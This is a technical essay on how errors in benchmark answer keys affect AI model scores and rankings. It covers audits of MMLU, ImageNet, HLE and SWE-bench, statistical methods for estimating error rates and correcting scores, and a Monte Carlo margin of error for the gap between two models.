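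In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up 73 per cent of the exam, but that figure can't be taken as the share of wrong keys, because ten of the team's 19 categories of defect concern the worked solution that accompanies a question, which doesn't affect the score. The team also revised questions only in fields where others could reliably reproduce the answer, such as mathematics and physics, so many of the uncertain questions may be sound.

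The models' scores can be used to estimate roughly how many questions have errors that affect grading. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If both figures refer to the same exam and those questions produced the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of its questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists the original exam as a legacy test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a refined version, HLE-Diamond, instead. None of these estimates applies to HLE-Diamond, because its makers selected its questions to reduce errors.

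Even for ordinary photographs, such as those in ImageNet, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's entire validation set, the images on which researchers usually compare models. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including a suspension bridge labelled as a pier. Another 3.8 per cent of the images, if counted separately from the wrong labels, contained nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, but the original benchmark accepts only one, so a model can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong.

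Human checking is not error-free either. The seven annotators on the project had training, reference material and suggestions from several models. The team expected to settle the guidelines before starting, but changed them repeatedly as new borderline cases came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time, and concluded that it was wrong in the other half.

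MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, has had more scrutiny than most. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample of its questions by hand and found errors in more than 9 per cent. Their estimate for the full benchmark is lower, 6.49 per cent, because they used stratified sampling to account for the different sizes of the subjects. Error rates also vary widely between subjects, and the paper's published version gives 57 per cent for the virology questions it examined. A simulation that applied 6.49 per cent to every subject would therefore greatly underestimate the errors in virology.

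### Finding suspect items from the models' answers

Checking thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often use the models' own answers to decide where to look. Stronger models should match a correct answer key more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel's method flags a key for review when they match it less often.

The method uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In Land and Bikel's version, the probability that model m matches the key on item i is

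P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with aᵢ setting its steepness. A very weak model matches the key with probability cᵢ, which is about 0.25 if it guesses among four options. A very strong model matches it with probability dᵢ, which should be close to 1 for a sound item. If the key is wrong, strong models agree on another answer and dᵢ is close to 0.

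Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, with 20,986 items in all. First they estimated the models' abilities, using only the 16,300 items on which success broadly followed overall ability, so that faulty items wouldn't distort the scale. They then fixed these abilities and fitted two curves to each item, one with dᵢ = 1 and one with dᵢ = 0. The first curve rises with ability and the second falls. An item's suspicion score is

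Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(dᵢ = 0) − ℓᵢ(dᵢ = 1),

where ℓᵢ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better.

In a simplified case, the weaker half of the models match the key 50 per cent of the time and the stronger half 5 per cent. A falling curve can fit both halves, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.45. The best-fitting rising curve is a flat line at 27.5 per cent, which gives −0.59. The suspicion score is the difference, about 0.14. If the stronger half instead matched the key 95 per cent of the time, the rising curve would fit better and the score would be negative.

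The curve-fitting method gave a positive score to 874 of the 19,164 items it could use. By Land and Bikel's reference labels, 95.0 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. When they ranked items only by how often the ten strongest models missed the key, the figure was 91.5 per cent, so much of the signal comes from the fact that strong models' answers tend to differ from wrong keys. The curve-fitting method also needs many models. Of its top 100 items, 98 per cent had wrong keys with the full set of models, but only 71 per cent did with seven.

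These percentages depend on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each key, because rechecking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical. A mistake that strong models share could therefore make a correct key look suspicious and then lead GPT-5.4 to label it as an error. Land and Bikel did check all the highest-scoring items by hand, except those in GPQA Diamond, which require specialist knowledge. They found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when another answer was also acceptable.

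For GPQA Diamond, they assumed that every key was correct and counted the six flagged items as false alarms. On such items, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones pick the same plausible wrong option, so the falling curve fits well even if the key is right. Some of the six may still have wrong keys. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect GPQA Diamond items by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong in one, ambiguity in another, and a repeated option in the third.

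### Precision and completeness

The precision of a set of flags is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and its completeness is the share of all faulty items that are flagged. An auditor who wants to fix answer keys cares mostly about precision, because checking false alarms wastes time. Estimating the error rate requires completeness as well.

According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of them, all twelve models gave the same answer and it contradicted the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Even if the key is right in all six unresolved cases, the models' unanimous disagreement identified wrong keys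 with 91 per cent precision.

One question is how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key is that both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because GDP counts only domestic production.

Completeness was much lower. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys Gema and colleagues had already corrected, and the models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those, or 40 per cent. If unanimity catches 40 per cent of all wrong keys, the 63 it caught imply a total of roughly 158, or 2.9 per cent of the questions. This assumes that the 85 known errors were about as easy to catch as the others. If reviewers and models tend to catch the same obvious errors, the true number is higher. The estimate also leaves out ambiguous questions, which is one reason it is well below the earlier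 audit's 6.49 per cent.

High precision on MMLU doesn't guarantee high precision elsewhere. MMLU is now easy for strong models, so when they all disagree with a key, the key is more likely to be wrong than the models. On hard questions, the models often make the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies agreement among eight candidate answers to medical questions. Unanimous answers contradicted the key 13.4 per cent of the time on one standard exam and 79.0 per cent of the time on a much harder one. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it is far more plausible that the candidate answers shared a mistake than that the harder exam has wrong keys for most of the questions with unanimous answers.

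Unanimous disagreement with an answer key should therefore be treated as a reason to check the key, not as proof of an error. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, all the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The paper calls these questions candidates for human review and does not count them as errors. In an older test with 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), near-unanimity against the key was rare but strong evidence of a faulty question. At least 36 models agreed on the same answer against the key on only seven of more than 12,000 questions, and six of those seven were faulty.

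Land and Bikel's figures imply that the flags caught roughly 56 per cent of the faulty items. Of the 874 flagged items, 81 per cent, or about 708, had a wrong key or no single best answer. Among the other 18,290, the share was only 3 per cent, but that is still about 549 items. Even a very low error rate among unflagged items can account for a large share of all errors when they far outnumber the flagged ones.

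Audits in which models read the questions and tests directly still miss errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for 24 known issues in a benchmark of biological data analysis. The best single model exactly identified 13, and all five together identified 20. Only one model noticed cases in which the automated grader favoured a single method of analysis, so an audit by any of the others would have missed that type of fault.

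Auditors have to check unflagged items to find out how many errors the flags miss. When experts did this for ImageNet in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the estimated error rate rose from 6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. OpenAI gave its deeper review only to the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. If 5 per cent of the other 445 tasks are broken, either of its totals would rise by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

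### Checking only what models get wrong

Many audits start with the items that strong models fail. This is efficient, because a strong model is usually marked wrong when the key is wrong. But if a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the grader marks it right, and auditors have no reason to check the item.

In the earlier example, the grader marked 360 of the model's 500 answers right, but the true total was 369 because the grader had rejected 12 correct answers and accepted 3 incorrect ones. Auditors who check only the 140 answers marked wrong will find the 12 and raise the total to 372, but they will miss the 3 wrongly accepted answers. The audit moves the score from 72.0 per cent, which is too low, to 74.4 per cent, which is too high but closer to the true score of 73.8 per cent.

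OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming problems. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. That rate may not hold for the rest of the benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with. The 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, which is a minimum because some of the other 362 could also be faulty. In particular, the audit would tend to miss problems whose tests are too weak to reject bad solutions, because o3 would be more likely to pass them.

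The SWE-Bench Pro reviews also suggest that weak tests are hard to find. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1 per cent. Both reviews looked only at tasks that had been flagged, partly using records of models' failures, so even the higher figure could be too low.

The bias can also favour one model over another. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, checked questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly according to the answer key. Correcting the key for one of these questions can raise that system's score but cannot lower it. The method would miss a wrong key that gave the system undeserved credit and denied a rival a point. According to the paper, the error rate for the whole benchmark "remains unmeasured".

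Still, a rise in scores after an audit does not prove bias, because strong models answer most questions correctly and so lose points on most questions with wrong keys. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every ImageNet validation image, whether or not a model had failed it, and accuracy still rose by up to 1.2 per cent for conventional image classifiers and by 5 to 6 per cent for multimodal language models. Part of that increase, however, came from accepting any of several correct labels.

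Models sometimes match wrong keys. One reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78 per cent of the suspect keys in Land and Bikel's preference benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have seen those keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the answers alone don't show which. Gema and colleagues suggest that models that match wrong keys in MMLU may have memorised them. An audit that checks only failed items would miss most of this undeserved credit.

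A simple remedy is to include items that models got right. *From Small to Large* used a language model to audit 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and a random 60 that all twelve solved. The auditor was not told which group a question came from. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, examined all 136 complaints and upheld 125. The upheld complaints covered 60 of the questions on which models disagreed (13 per cent), at least 59 of those that every model missed (55 per cent), and therefore at most 6 of those that every model solved (10 per cent). The error rate among failed questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate among solved ones, and 60 solved questions are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

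### From a random audit to an error rate

When auditors choose items at random, whether they check a key doesn't depend on any model's answer. Suppose they check n items and find k faulty ones. If they initially considered every error rate equally plausible, their knowledge of the rate r now follows a beta distribution, whose density is

p(r) ∝ rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The distribution is wide after a small audit and narrows as n grows.

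On the 500-item benchmark where model A leads model B by eight items, an auditor checks 100 items at random and finds four wrong keys. With k = 4 and n = 100, the distribution for the error rate has a mean of 4.9 per cent, and its middle 95 per cent runs from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. The range is lopsided because the rate can't fall below zero. It also depends a little on the auditor's starting assumption, and would be lower for someone who already had good reason to think high rates unlikely.

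The auditor can correct the four keys, but the other 400 remain unchecked. Each trial of a Monte Carlo simulation draws an error rate from the beta distribution, then marks each of the 400 keys as wrong with that probability. The average number of wrong keys is about 20, and 95 per cent of the trials give between 5 and 42. A's lead is only eight items, so label errors could easily still matter even after a fifth of the benchmark has been checked.

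Halving the width of an audit's 95 per cent range takes about four times as many checks. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 tasks chosen at random from the 1,534 in BIRD, a database-query benchmark. The review found 68 errors, which gives an error rate of 34 per cent with a 95 per cent range of about 28 to 41.

If an audit checks n random items and finds no errors, the error rate is below roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, reviewers read 119 items that an automated audit had not flagged and found no faulty answer keys, so at most about 2.5 per cent of the unflagged items should have one. Checks like this let an auditor estimate the number of errors among unflagged items and add it to the number confirmed among flagged ones.

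These calculations treat each checked item as independent evidence, which is wrong when items share a source. *VeRA* (2026) reports an audit that found no errors in 209 automatically generated mathematics problems, which puts the error rate below 1.4 per cent. But some of the problems were variants that used the same program to compute the answer, so one bug could have made several answer keys wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the upper limit on the error rate to 2.0 per cent.

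Copying can spread errors between benchmarks too. Land and Bikel traced a question about a hawk dropping its prey to a collection that gave the answer as 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, includes a ten-option version with 198.7 marked correct. The mistake was then carried over into JudgeBench, a benchmark for models that evaluate answers. Someone who compares two models on both benchmarks would count the same wrong answer key twice.

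Random selection also can't correct for the checkers' own mistakes. Suppose they recognise a faulty key with probability s and wrongly reject a sound one with probability f. If they report a share q of the items as faulty, the true rate is approximately

r = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the audit of 100 items, q is 4 per cent. If the checkers catch 80 per cent of faulty keys and never reject a sound one, the estimated error rate is 5.0 per cent. If they also reject 2 per cent of sound keys, the estimate drops to 2.6 per cent. When errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to false alarms. A second review of the reported errors can reduce the number of false alarms. A simulation can also draw plausible values of s and f, along with the error rate, in each trial.

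## When label errors shrink a gap and when they reverse it

Suppose an audit finds that 5 per cent of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong. If the wrong keys are spread at random, they narrow the gap between two models, but the better model still tends to score higher. If one model's mistakes tend to match the wrong keys, that model can score higher than a better one.

### How random errors change a score

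Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has k options per question and the wrong answer key on a share e of its questions. Each wrong key is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong options, and whether a key is wrong is independent of the model's answer. Let p be the model's true accuracy, the probability that it answers a question correctly.

The model can earn a point by answering correctly on a question with a sound key, which has probability p(1 − e). It can also earn one by luck, if its answer and the key are both wrong and happen to be the same option. That has probability (1 − p)e/(k − 1). The expected score is therefore

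E[S] = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e/(k − 1),

and collecting the terms in p gives

E[S] = e/(k − 1) + p(1 − ek/(k − 1)).

This is a straight line in p. Subtracting one model's expected score from another's removes the constant and leaves

expected gap = (p_A − p_B)(1 − ek/(k − 1)).

If 5 per cent of the keys are wrong and each question has four options, the factor is 1 − 0.05 × 4/3, or 0.933. A model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent has an expected score of 76.3 per cent, and one with 78 per cent has 74.5, so a true gap of 2.0 points shrinks to about 1.9.

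If the model writes its own answer, such as a number or a phrase, there are so many possible wrong answers that a random mistake will hardly ever match a wrong key. The lucky points disappear, the expected score is p(1 − e), and gaps shrink by the factor 1 − e. For 5 per cent wrong keys the results are:

| Answer format | Expected score at 80% true accuracy | Factor for gaps | A true gap of 2.0 points becomes |
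|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 77.0 | 0.900 | 1.80 |
| 4 options | 76.3 | 0.933 | 1.87 |
| 10 options | 76.1 | 0.944 | 1.89 |
| Free answers | 76.0 | 0.950 | 1.90 |

Gaps shrink most with two options because wrong answers match wrong keys most often there, and the weaker model has more wrong answers. The shrinkage is still small at this error rate. If 30 per cent of the keys were wrong, gaps on a four-option benchmark would shrink to 60 per cent of their true size. They would vanish if 75 per cent of the keys were wrong, because the keys would then be no better than random guesses.

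### The ceiling on a perfect model

A perfect model is marked wrong on every question with a wrong key, so it scores 1 − e, or 95 per cent here. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. It assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, and that within each class the correct label is more common than any wrong one. Under these assumptions, no classifier's expected accuracy against the faulty labels can exceed 1 − e, and a classifier that approaches this limit must also approach perfect accuracy against the correct labels.

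The theorem applies to expected accuracy over an unlimited supply of new items, so a model can still exceed the ceiling on one particular benchmark. If exactly 5 per cent of the keys are wrong and a model scores 97 per cent, it must have matched a wrong key on at least 2 per cent of the items.

When a model's accuracy is near 100 per cent, many of its recorded failures are correct answers that the grader rejected. If 5 per cent of the answer keys are wrong, such answers make up about 7 per cent of recorded failures for a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, but about 62 per cent for a model with 97 per cent. Wrong keys also distort comparisons of error rates. With free-form answers, a model that is wrong on 4 per cent of questions makes twice as many mistakes as one that is wrong on 2 per cent, but their recorded failure rates are 8.8 and 6.9 per cent, so it appears to make only about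 a quarter more.

Researchers noticed this problem long before language models. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) cites *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) for the result that if 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of 6 per cent appears to have an error rate 15 per cent higher than that. The formula for two options gives the same result, since 0.06 × 0.99 + 0.94 × 0.01 is 6.9 per cent. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from users or outside reviewers had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

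### The case for trusting the ranking

The formula suggests that a benchmark with many wrong keys can still rank models correctly. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Whether a key is wrong has nothing to do with how any of the models answers the question.
2. The formula for the expected score therefore applies to every model, with the same e and k.
3. Since the factor 1 − ek/(k − 1) is positive at any realistic error rate, the model with the higher true accuracy has the higher expected score.
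4. On a large benchmark, actual scores are close to expected scores, so the ranking is correct.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, supports the conclusion with the history of image classification. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls rankings, as opposed to scores, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Part of the evidence is ImageNot, a dataset filled with noisy data from the web, so the ranking held despite a great deal of bad data. Every design was trained from scratch, so none could benefit from having seen more of the data than its rivals.

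Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, turned the argument into a theorem about benchmark design. Benchmark makers often pay several people to label each item and then take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt proved that, if the aim is to find the better of two binary classifiers with a fixed and sufficiently large number of labels, it is better to collect one label for each of many items.

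Suppose the budget is 1,500 labels, each correct with probability q = 0.8. The true gap between the classifiers is 5 points, and they disagree on 20 per cent of items.

| | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy of the final label | 80% | 89.6% |
| Expected gap | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
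| Chance that the better classifier scores higher | 99.5% | 97.7% |

Voting over three labels per item makes the labels more accurate, so the gap shrinks less, but having only a third as many items increases the sampling error by a larger factor. With one label per item, the expected gap is the true gap times 2q − 1, the earlier factor for two options with e = 1 − q. Voting over three labels multiplies that expected gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels to triple the number of items divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73.

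This comparison gives only the intuition. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an unlikely average falls as the sample grows. For small budgets, which the theorem doesn't cover, they searched more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found that one label per item always did best. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* also supports ranking with imperfect labels. It describes a statistical test that can reliably rank two classifiers as long as the source of the reference labels is better than random.

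Dorner and Hardt's result applies to spending a budget while building a benchmark, when each extra label on an old item means one fewer new item. It doesn't justify leaving known errors in a finished benchmark, because correcting a wrong answer key doesn't reduce the number of items. Dorner and Hardt also recommend more labels per item when a classifier's exact accuracy matters more than its rank, or when finding new items is expensive, as it is for expert-level science questions. They leave benchmarks with more than two classes as an open problem, so the theorem doesn't cover four-option questions or free answers.

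It also does not make small gaps easy to detect. In one of their examples, the labels and all but one of the classifiers are 75 per cent accurate, and the remaining classifier is 10 points better. With 1,500 labels, their method is guaranteed to find the better classifier among about 17 rivals with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The same guarantee for a 1.6-point gap would take roughly 34,000 labels, even with only one rival. Chen and colleagues consider 1,000 faulty labels enough for choosing between versions of a model, because the measured accuracy is then very unlikely to be more than 4.8 points too high. That margin is small enough to reject a bad version, but it is three times as large as the 1.6-point gap.

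### When the errors do not balance

Even if wrong keys fall at random, they fall on particular items, and one model may have earned more points on those items than the other. Suppose that on a benchmark of 500 free-answer questions, A alone correctly answers 51 and B alone correctly answers 49, so A's true lead is two items. A wrong key on any of these 100 items takes a point from the model that earned it. With 5 per cent wrong keys, the two models lose about five such points in total, but the split is up to chance. The standard deviation of the net effect on the gap is

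√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.2 items,

which is more than A's lead. About 13 per cent of the time B comes out ahead, and about 12 per cent of the time they tie. On a benchmark a hundred times as large, with the same percentages, A's lead would be 200 items and the standard deviation only 22, so a reversal would be practically impossible.

More items don't help if label errors are more common on the kinds of question that one model is good at. Dorner and Hardt's theorem does allow some dependence of this kind. Let P_b be the share of items on which only the better classifier is right, and q_b the accuracy of the labels on those items. Let P_w and q_w be the same quantities for items on which only the worse classifier is right. With two classes, the expected gap is

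(2q_b − 1)P_b − (2q_w − 1)P_w.

The theorem assumes that q_b is at least as large as q_w, which guarantees that the better classifier has a positive expected lead. Dorner and Hardt argue that this assumption will usually hold, because the items a better classifier misses tend to be hard ones, on which annotators also make more mistakes.

That is plausible if the worse classifier is mostly guessing, but the opposite can also happen. Suppose the better one is ahead because it solves hard items, and loses points mainly through careless slips on easy ones. It alone is right on 12 per cent of items, mostly hard, where 85 per cent of the labels are correct. The worse one alone is right on 10 per cent, mostly easy, where 98 per cent are correct. The true gap is 2 points in favour of the better classifier, but the expected recorded gap is

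0.70 × 12 − 0.96 × 10 = −1.2 points.

The worse classifier scores higher, although neither has seen the labels. A majority vote over three labels per item would improve the labels most on the hard items and put the better classifier ahead by an expected 0.6 points. This works only if annotators err independently. If most of them misread a question in the same way, the majority label will still be wrong.

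Subjects can have the same effect as difficulty. MMLU has so many errors in virology that a model whose strength is virology loses more points to wrong answer keys than one that is strong elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a perfect model comes first, but not that two imperfect models are in the right order, so it doesn't rule out a reversal here.

Chest X-rays provide a real example of how uneven labels can favour the weaker competitor. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, and took the majority vote as the answer key. They scored three other radiologists and several AI models on the same images, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms. When the task was to detect medical support devices, the other radiologists scored 0.98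 on images where the five agreed, leading GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points. On images where the five had split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the four models tested averaged 0.76.

Purely random errors would have narrowed the radiologists' lead without reversing it. The models' 4-point advantage may be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the loss of the radiologists' 22-point lead. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for items with high and low agreement, because a single average can make a weak model look as good as an expert.

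### Models that match the wrong keys

The most direct cause of differential error, which helps or harms one model more than another, is a model that tends to give the same wrong answers as the key. Let a be a model's accuracy on items with sound keys and m the share of wrong keys that it matches. Its score is then exactly

S = (1 − e)a + em,

so a model gains e points for every point by which its m exceeds a rival's. One reward model in Land and Bikel's audit matched suspect keys at a rate 40 points above that of similar models. On a benchmark with 5 per cent wrong keys, a difference that large would be worth 2.0 points, more than A's lead over B.

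Memorisation is one way to get a high m. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight possible inputs in two classes and a quarter of the labels wrong. A classifier that fits eight labelled examples perfectly agrees with 100 per cent of their labels but is right on only 75 per cent of the inputs. With 32 examples, some inputs appear several times with conflicting labels, so the best classifier can agree with only 75 per cent of the labels, but it is right on every input. If each were graded on the labels it trained on, the first classifier would score 25 points higher despite being less accurate.

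Such cases are hard to rule out for language models, because they train on vast amounts of web text that may include benchmark questions and answer keys. Hardt warns that a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test", and suggests fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of earlier practice but doesn't remove a memorised key.

A model can also share the annotators' mistakes without having seen the key. It may, for example, get February 2100 wrong for the same reason as the question's author. *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark with naturally occurring label errors, measures this on items that are known to be mislabeled and that the model has not trained on. It counts how often the model's prediction matches the wrong label. A high rate means the model has learned the kinds of mistake that annotators make.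 Shared mistakes also undermine the formula for free answers, which assumes that a model's mistakes never match a wrong key. That assumption is most likely to fail for natural mistakes.

The same problem arises when a language model writes the keys or judges the answers. Hardt notes that such judges are biased in their own favour, and a related model may well share some of their mistakes. If the judge's keys are wrong on 5 per cent of items and a related model gives the same wrong answer on half of those, that model gains 2.5 points over a rival that never matches a wrong key. Statistical methods can reduce the bias by comparing the judge's labels with a few correct human ones. But Hardt says that if the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible method helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

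Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and five of the answer keys are wrong. Model X gives more correct answers than model Y, both on the items with correct keys and on those with wrong keys. Y can still score higher, reversing the gap, because it has memorised four of the wrong keys.

| | 95 items with sound keys | 5 items with wrong keys | True score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82 correct | 5 correct, 0 match the key | 87 | 82 |
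| Y | 80 correct | 1 correct, 4 match the key | 81 | 84 |

Model X is really 6 points better than model Y, but the leaderboard shows Y ahead by 2. If label errors had affected both models at random, X would still lead by more than 5 points on average.

### Correcting the scores

If the error rate is known and the errors are random, solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

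p̂ = (S − e/(k − 1)) / (1 − ek/(k − 1)).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who in 1978 used the same algebra to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. The formula for audits whose checkers make mistakes works the same way. With 5 per cent of keys wrong and four options per question, the estimate is 75.4 per cent for model A, which scored 72.0 per cent, and 73.6 per cent for model B, which scored 70.4 per cent.

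The correction also widens the margin of error, because dividing by 0.933 increases the random variation in the score. A's sampling margin grows from 3.9 to 4.2 points. The gap between A and B grows from 1.6 to 1.7 points, but its margin grows by the same proportion, so correcting for a known error rate can't make a doubtful gap convincing.

Lam and Stork expressed this loss as the number of items with unreliable labels needed to match one item with a perfect label. They found that this number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. With 5 per cent wrong keys and four options, the formula above gives about 1.3 for a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, rising to about 3.7 for a model with 98 per cent.

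The error rate is usually uncertain. The random audit that found four wrong keys in 100 gave a 95 per cent range from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. Correcting A's score with these two rates, without fixing the keys, gives a range from 73.0 to 79.1 per cent. The corrected gap varies much less, from 1.6 to 1.8 points, because both models' scores move together. The estimate can exceed 100 per cent if the assumed error rate is too high, or if the rate is right but the model has matched some of the wrong keys. For example, a score of 97 per cent would become 102 per cent at an error rate of 5 per cent.

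Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, compares estimating a classifier's accuracy from imperfect labels to grading a quiz with answer keys from teaching assistants who have poor handwriting. Both the keys and the student's own answers are evidence about the right answers, and Su's method combines them to calculate a distribution for the student's accuracy. It doesn't choose a single corrected key, because any mistake in that key would carry over into the score. The method still needs a model of how labellers make mistakes. Su cites an earlier comparison in which estimates that assumed independent labellers became less reliable as the labellers' mistakes became more alike.

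A correction that uses the same error rates for both models doesn't help when the errors are differential. In the 100-item example, with four options, it raises X from 82 to 86.1 and Y from 84 to 88.2, so Y's false lead grows from 2.0 to 2.1 points. A shared correction widens every gap between scores by the same factor, so it can never change their order.

Without assuming anything about where the errors fall, we can only say that 5 per cent wrong keys would put the true gap within 10 points of the recorded gap, because correcting one key can move the gap by at most two items.

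Correcting for differential error requires separate error rates for each model. In the example, the grader rejected 5 of X's 87 correct answers and accepted none of its 13 wrong ones. It rejected 1 of Y's 81 correct answers and accepted 4 of its 19 wrong ones. The same algebra recovers the true scores of 87 and 81 from these rates, but an auditor can learn the rates only by checking the keys alongside both models' answers.

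An auditor who only needs the gap between two models can skip every item on which they gave the same answer. The remaining items include some that the grader marked wrong for both models. For example, suppose a question asks how many days February 2100 has, and the key is 29. If A answers 28 and B answers 30, neither gets a point, but correcting the key to 28 gives one to A.

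## A Monte Carlo margin of error for the gap between two models

An auditor who has checked every item on which two models gave different answers can calculate their true gap exactly. More often, auditors have checked only a sample and know roughly how common wrong answer keys are, much as Donner knew roughly how many citations a database misses. They can apply Donner's method by drawing many possible corrected versions of the answer keys, scoring both models on each version, and measuring how much the gap varies.

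### The procedure

As the audits showed, the chance that a key is wrong depends on how the models answered. *SALUS* provides figures for BIRD, a benchmark of questions in ordinary English about databases. The key to each question is a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader runs the key and the model's query and compares the results.

Four language models answered the 200 items in the random audit, where 34 per cent of the keys were wrong. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 60 of the 85 keys that most of the models contradicted were wrong (71 per cent), compared with about 8 of the other 115 (7 per cent). A simulation that used 34 per cent for every item would therefore be far off in both groups.

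The procedure therefore starts by sorting the items:

1. Put each item in one of five groups: both models right, only A right, only B right, both wrong with the same answer, or both wrong with different answers.
2. Check a random sample of each group and correct any wrong keys.
3. In each trial, draw an error rate for each group from the beta distribution that its audit supports.
4. For every unchecked item, draw whether the key is wrong, using the group's rate.
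5. If it is wrong, draw whether the correct answer is A's, B's or neither's (or the one they share).
6. Score both models against the same drawn keys and record the gap.
7. Repeat many times, then report the middle 95 per cent of the gaps and the share of trials in which the leader is still ahead.

Step 5 doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because the gap depends only on whether each model gave it. If a question is ambiguous, both models' answers can count as correct in a draw, which makes the item a tie.

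In symbols, let xᵢ be 1 if only A is right on item i under the drawn keys, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The gap in items is then

G = Σ xᵢ.

### A lead of eight items

Suppose A and B take another 500-item benchmark, easier than the earlier one. A scores 92.0 per cent and B 90.4, so A again leads by eight items, or 1.6 points. Both are marked right on 440 items, only A on 20, only B on 12, and neither on 28. On 8 of those 28, they give different answers.

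This example uses invented error rates. The answer key is wrong on 1 per cent of the items where both models were marked right, 15 per cent of the discordant items, where only one was marked right, and 50 per cent of the items where both were marked wrong. When the key is wrong on a discordant item, the model marked wrong is right 70 per cent of the time. When the key is wrong on an item where both were marked wrong and the models gave the same answer, that answer is right 80 per cent of the time. If they gave different answers, one of the two is right 80 per cent of the time, and it is equally likely to be A's or B's.

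These rates imply about 23 wrong keys, or 4.6 per cent of the benchmark. The table shows what one item in each group adds to the gap.

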